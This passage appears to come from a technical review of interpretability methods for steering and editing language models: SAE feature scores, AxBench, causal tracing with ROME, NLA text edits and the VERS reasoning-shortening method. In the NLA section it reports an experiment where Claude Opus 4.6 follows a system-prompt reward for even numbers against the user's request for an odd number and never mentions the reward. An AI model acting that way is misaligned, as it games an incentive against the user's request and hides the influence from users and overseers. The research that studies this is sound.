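*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two features of Google's Gemma 2 models. One fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying the other feature made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, even though that feature doesn't fire most strongly on "hair".

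They measure this difference with two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, found by applying the model's own final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the direction. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the increase in

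(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the rank of the list's best-placed token among all V tokens in the vocabulary, and p is its probability. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has scores of 0 and 0.81.

Few features in the sample had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, and output scores were high in late ones. Even when both scores are high, a feature's effect on the output may differ from what the texts that activate it suggest. One feature that fires on "contact" made the model write "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

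Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, described features by their effects on the output in two ways. They either used the model's weights to compute which tokens a feature promotes, as Arad and colleagues did, or amplified the feature on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. They then compared these descriptions with ones based on texts that activate the feature.

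In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In the output test, the model under study writes three sets of passages, one with the feature amplified and two with a different random feature amplified in each. A judge picks the set that best matches the description, so chance is 33%.

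For one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time. Descriptions based on the weights passed 57% of the time, and those based on measured changes passed 55%, so an engineer can write a useful description of a feature's effect without an intervention. The descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence improved results on both tests.

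The comparison also included the Llama neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score, which measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations. These did best on the input test, passing 90% of the time, but still did worse on the output test than descriptions based on the neurons' effects.

Sometimes an engineer needs to know both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". However, the output test is fairly easy because it compares the feature with random ones instead of similar ones.

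### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering separately, using 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, methods had to separate texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, including hard negatives that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, a language model rated answers to ordinary instructions from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

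3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so mentioning the concept can't make up for ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature with the best AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
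| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering. LoReFT and LoRA are forms of fine-tuning. The top three methods were statistically tied on detection. Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning.

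The two SAE rows test whether a discriminative score can help choose what to edit. Choosing the feature that best separated labeled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

An invented example shows how a direction can be excellent for detection and poor for steering. Suppose a concept adds c to the first of two neurons, and something unrelated adds n to both, so the activation is (c + n, n). The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly c. Its direction is (1, −1). But adding this direction to an activation adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated thing, because

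(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1)

The difference in means would be (1, 0) if n has the same average with and without the concept. This may partly explain why difference in means steered better than the probe, though Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

*AxBench* acknowledges that its SAE results partly reflect the quality of the labels. Arad and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the choice of features. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering scores in the two layers of Gemma 2 9B were 0.55 and 0.47, against 0.19 and 0.14 in *AxBench*. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their own run without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. It also discards features without replacing them, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants to steer a concept whose feature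 was discarded.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide the strongest evidence that discrimination can guide steering. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, using a version of F1 that penalizes false alarms as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. They also used Arad and colleagues' output score to select features, but removing it made only a modest difference.

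This contradicts the result for features chosen by AUROC less directly than it seems to. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and had to find a feature for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept up to 50 of the best matches between any feature and any common tag. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags were also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting improved with them too. A feature that matches a simple concept very closely may often be good for steering, but an engineer can't count on finding one for the concept they need.

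Across whole SAEs, detection-style scores are only weakly related to steering performance. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared their scores on a detection-style test with their steering scores. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher detection-style score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. These features steered better than those chosen by output score, but the correlation between detection-style score and steering disappeared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing only the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal. A discriminative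 score can be reasonable for shortlisting features, but choosing among them requires measuring their effects on the output.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Measuring one kind of effect may not be enough either. In 2023, researchers commonly corrected a fact in a language model by finding the layers that seemed to store it and editing the weights there. They usually found those layers with causal tracing. In this method, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the tokens for the subject. In this example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time and record how much of the probability returns.

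In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer, to edit 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

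Edits succeeded so often that there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. The average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection with other editing methods and other measures of success. In one variant of the task, designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results did help predict success, though much less than the choice of layer did.

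Causal tracing is itself an intervention, so this warning applies to the interventionist standard too. Restoring an activation shows that it carries information the model can use. It doesn't show what will happen if someone rewrites the weights at that layer, so the most relevant test is the edit the engineer intends to make.

### Rewriting an NLA's text

With an NLA, an engineer can describe the desired change in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the NLA's text and steer with the difference between the two rebuilt activations:

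Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where AR is the reconstructor and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. With α at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

In the couplet about the carrot, the researchers edited the text for the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. At α = 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

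This shows that the direction obtained from the text can change the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the original activation held a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". A direction built from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might promote the word "mouse" in any context. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the reconstruction. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

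The edit from "rewarded" to "penalized" avoids the problem of promoting a word. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took five NLA texts for the formula's last character, edited them to say that even numbers were penalized, averaged the resulting differences, and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

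Since the edit changed only how the text described the reward, it is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice. But a simpler explanation could be that the edit only weakened the model's representation of the formula. The model gives odd numbers by default, so this would have the same effect as changing the represented reward to a penalty. The random vector is only a partial control, because it may not disturb the relevant part of the activation. A more informative test would start with a formula that penalizes even numbers and change "penalized" to "rewarded". If the model then gave even numbers, weakening its representation of the formula couldn't explain the result.

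The behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

### Shortening a model's reasoning

Both of those edits act on a single token. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tests whether edited NLA texts can change how a model reasons over a whole answer. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, in paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait", and many of these checks don't change the answer. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at 35 points in one solution, each just before such a paragraph. The last part of each NLA text predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed sentence predicting that the derivation would continue, rebuilt an activation from each version, and averaged the differences into one direction, N.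 While the model solves other problems, VERS adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

For comparison, he built a direction D without the NLA, using 297 correct solutions. D is the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait" paragraphs, so it comes directly from contrasting examples. The table compares N and D with a prompt asking for concise answers and with random directions of the same length as N. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that the model solves reliably, and MATH-500 is harder. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

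| Method | Tokens saved, GSM8K | Accuracy | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (edited NLA texts) | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| D (no NLA) | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Concise prompt | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random directions | −18.9% to 0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 |

N saves more tokens than D but lowers accuracy more. The two ran at different strengths, which Vitenko had chosen on separate questions. In an earlier test at equal strength, both removed about 90% of the doubting paragraphs, but N shortened the median reasoning by 55% and D by only 27%. N therefore does more than suppress the words that mark doubt. The prompt is a serious alternative, since it needs no access to activations. On the 322 GSM8K questions outside the easy set, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while N left it about the same.

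Vitenko didn't test whether the NLA's descriptions of the activations contributed anything. The reconstructor alone might produce a similar direction from handwritten sentences about checking and continuing. His results give some reason to suspect this, because the direction seems to depend more on his wording than on the verbalizer's descriptions. Directions from different solutions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, while rewording the replacement sentence lowered the average similarity to 0.75.

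The meaning of an edit also didn't always predict its effect. A direction built from the same 35 points, but with a sentence predicting more doubt, didn't measurably increase doubt, while reversing N at low strength nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs. The two directions were almost at right angles, although the sentences used to build them describe opposite changes.

Distinguishing useful checks from redundant ones didn't make the edit more selective either. A probe on the activations predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. Vitenko used the probe to switch the steering off before such checks. This saved fewer tokens than switching it off equally often at random (20.1% versus 29.5%), and accuracy was no higher.

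### Testing the edit itself

Before relying on an edit, an engineer should measure its effect at several strengths and compare it with a prompt's effect. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every steering method, so a large effect on the target behaviour isn't enough. The edit should also work when the request is worded differently. Hase and colleagues check this for factual edits by paraphrasing each edited prompt.

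To test whether the effect is specific to the chosen direction, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random directions of the same length. This rules out that any large disturbance would produce the effect, but a random direction is unlikely to resemble anything the model uses, so an edit with a different meaning is a stricter control. Vitenko made single edits at paragraph breaks where the model normally went on to doubt its work 8.8% of the time. An edit predicting doubt raised this to 35.1%, while an edit predicting continuation lowered it to 6.5%, as did a random vector. At breaks where doubt normally followed 96.5% of the time, the continuation edit lowered this to 74.2% and a random vector to 94.1%, while the doubt edit left it almost unchanged.

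The edit should also leave unrelated inputs alone. For an edited fact, Hase and colleagues measure this with a neighborhood score:

1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer for a similar subject before and after the edit. Suppose an engineer edits a model to place Paris in Italy, and the probability of "Italy" for Marseille rises from 0.01 to 0.41. The score is 1 − 0.40/0.99 = 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. An edit could be completely successful for Paris and still have this side effect.

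The equivalent for steering is to run the model on tasks where the edit should make no difference or could do harm. VERS lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 3 to 7 points in all four Qwen models tested, and at full strength the smallest switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts. The edited descriptions contained only predictions that the derivation would continue, so they would have given an engineer no reason to expect these results.
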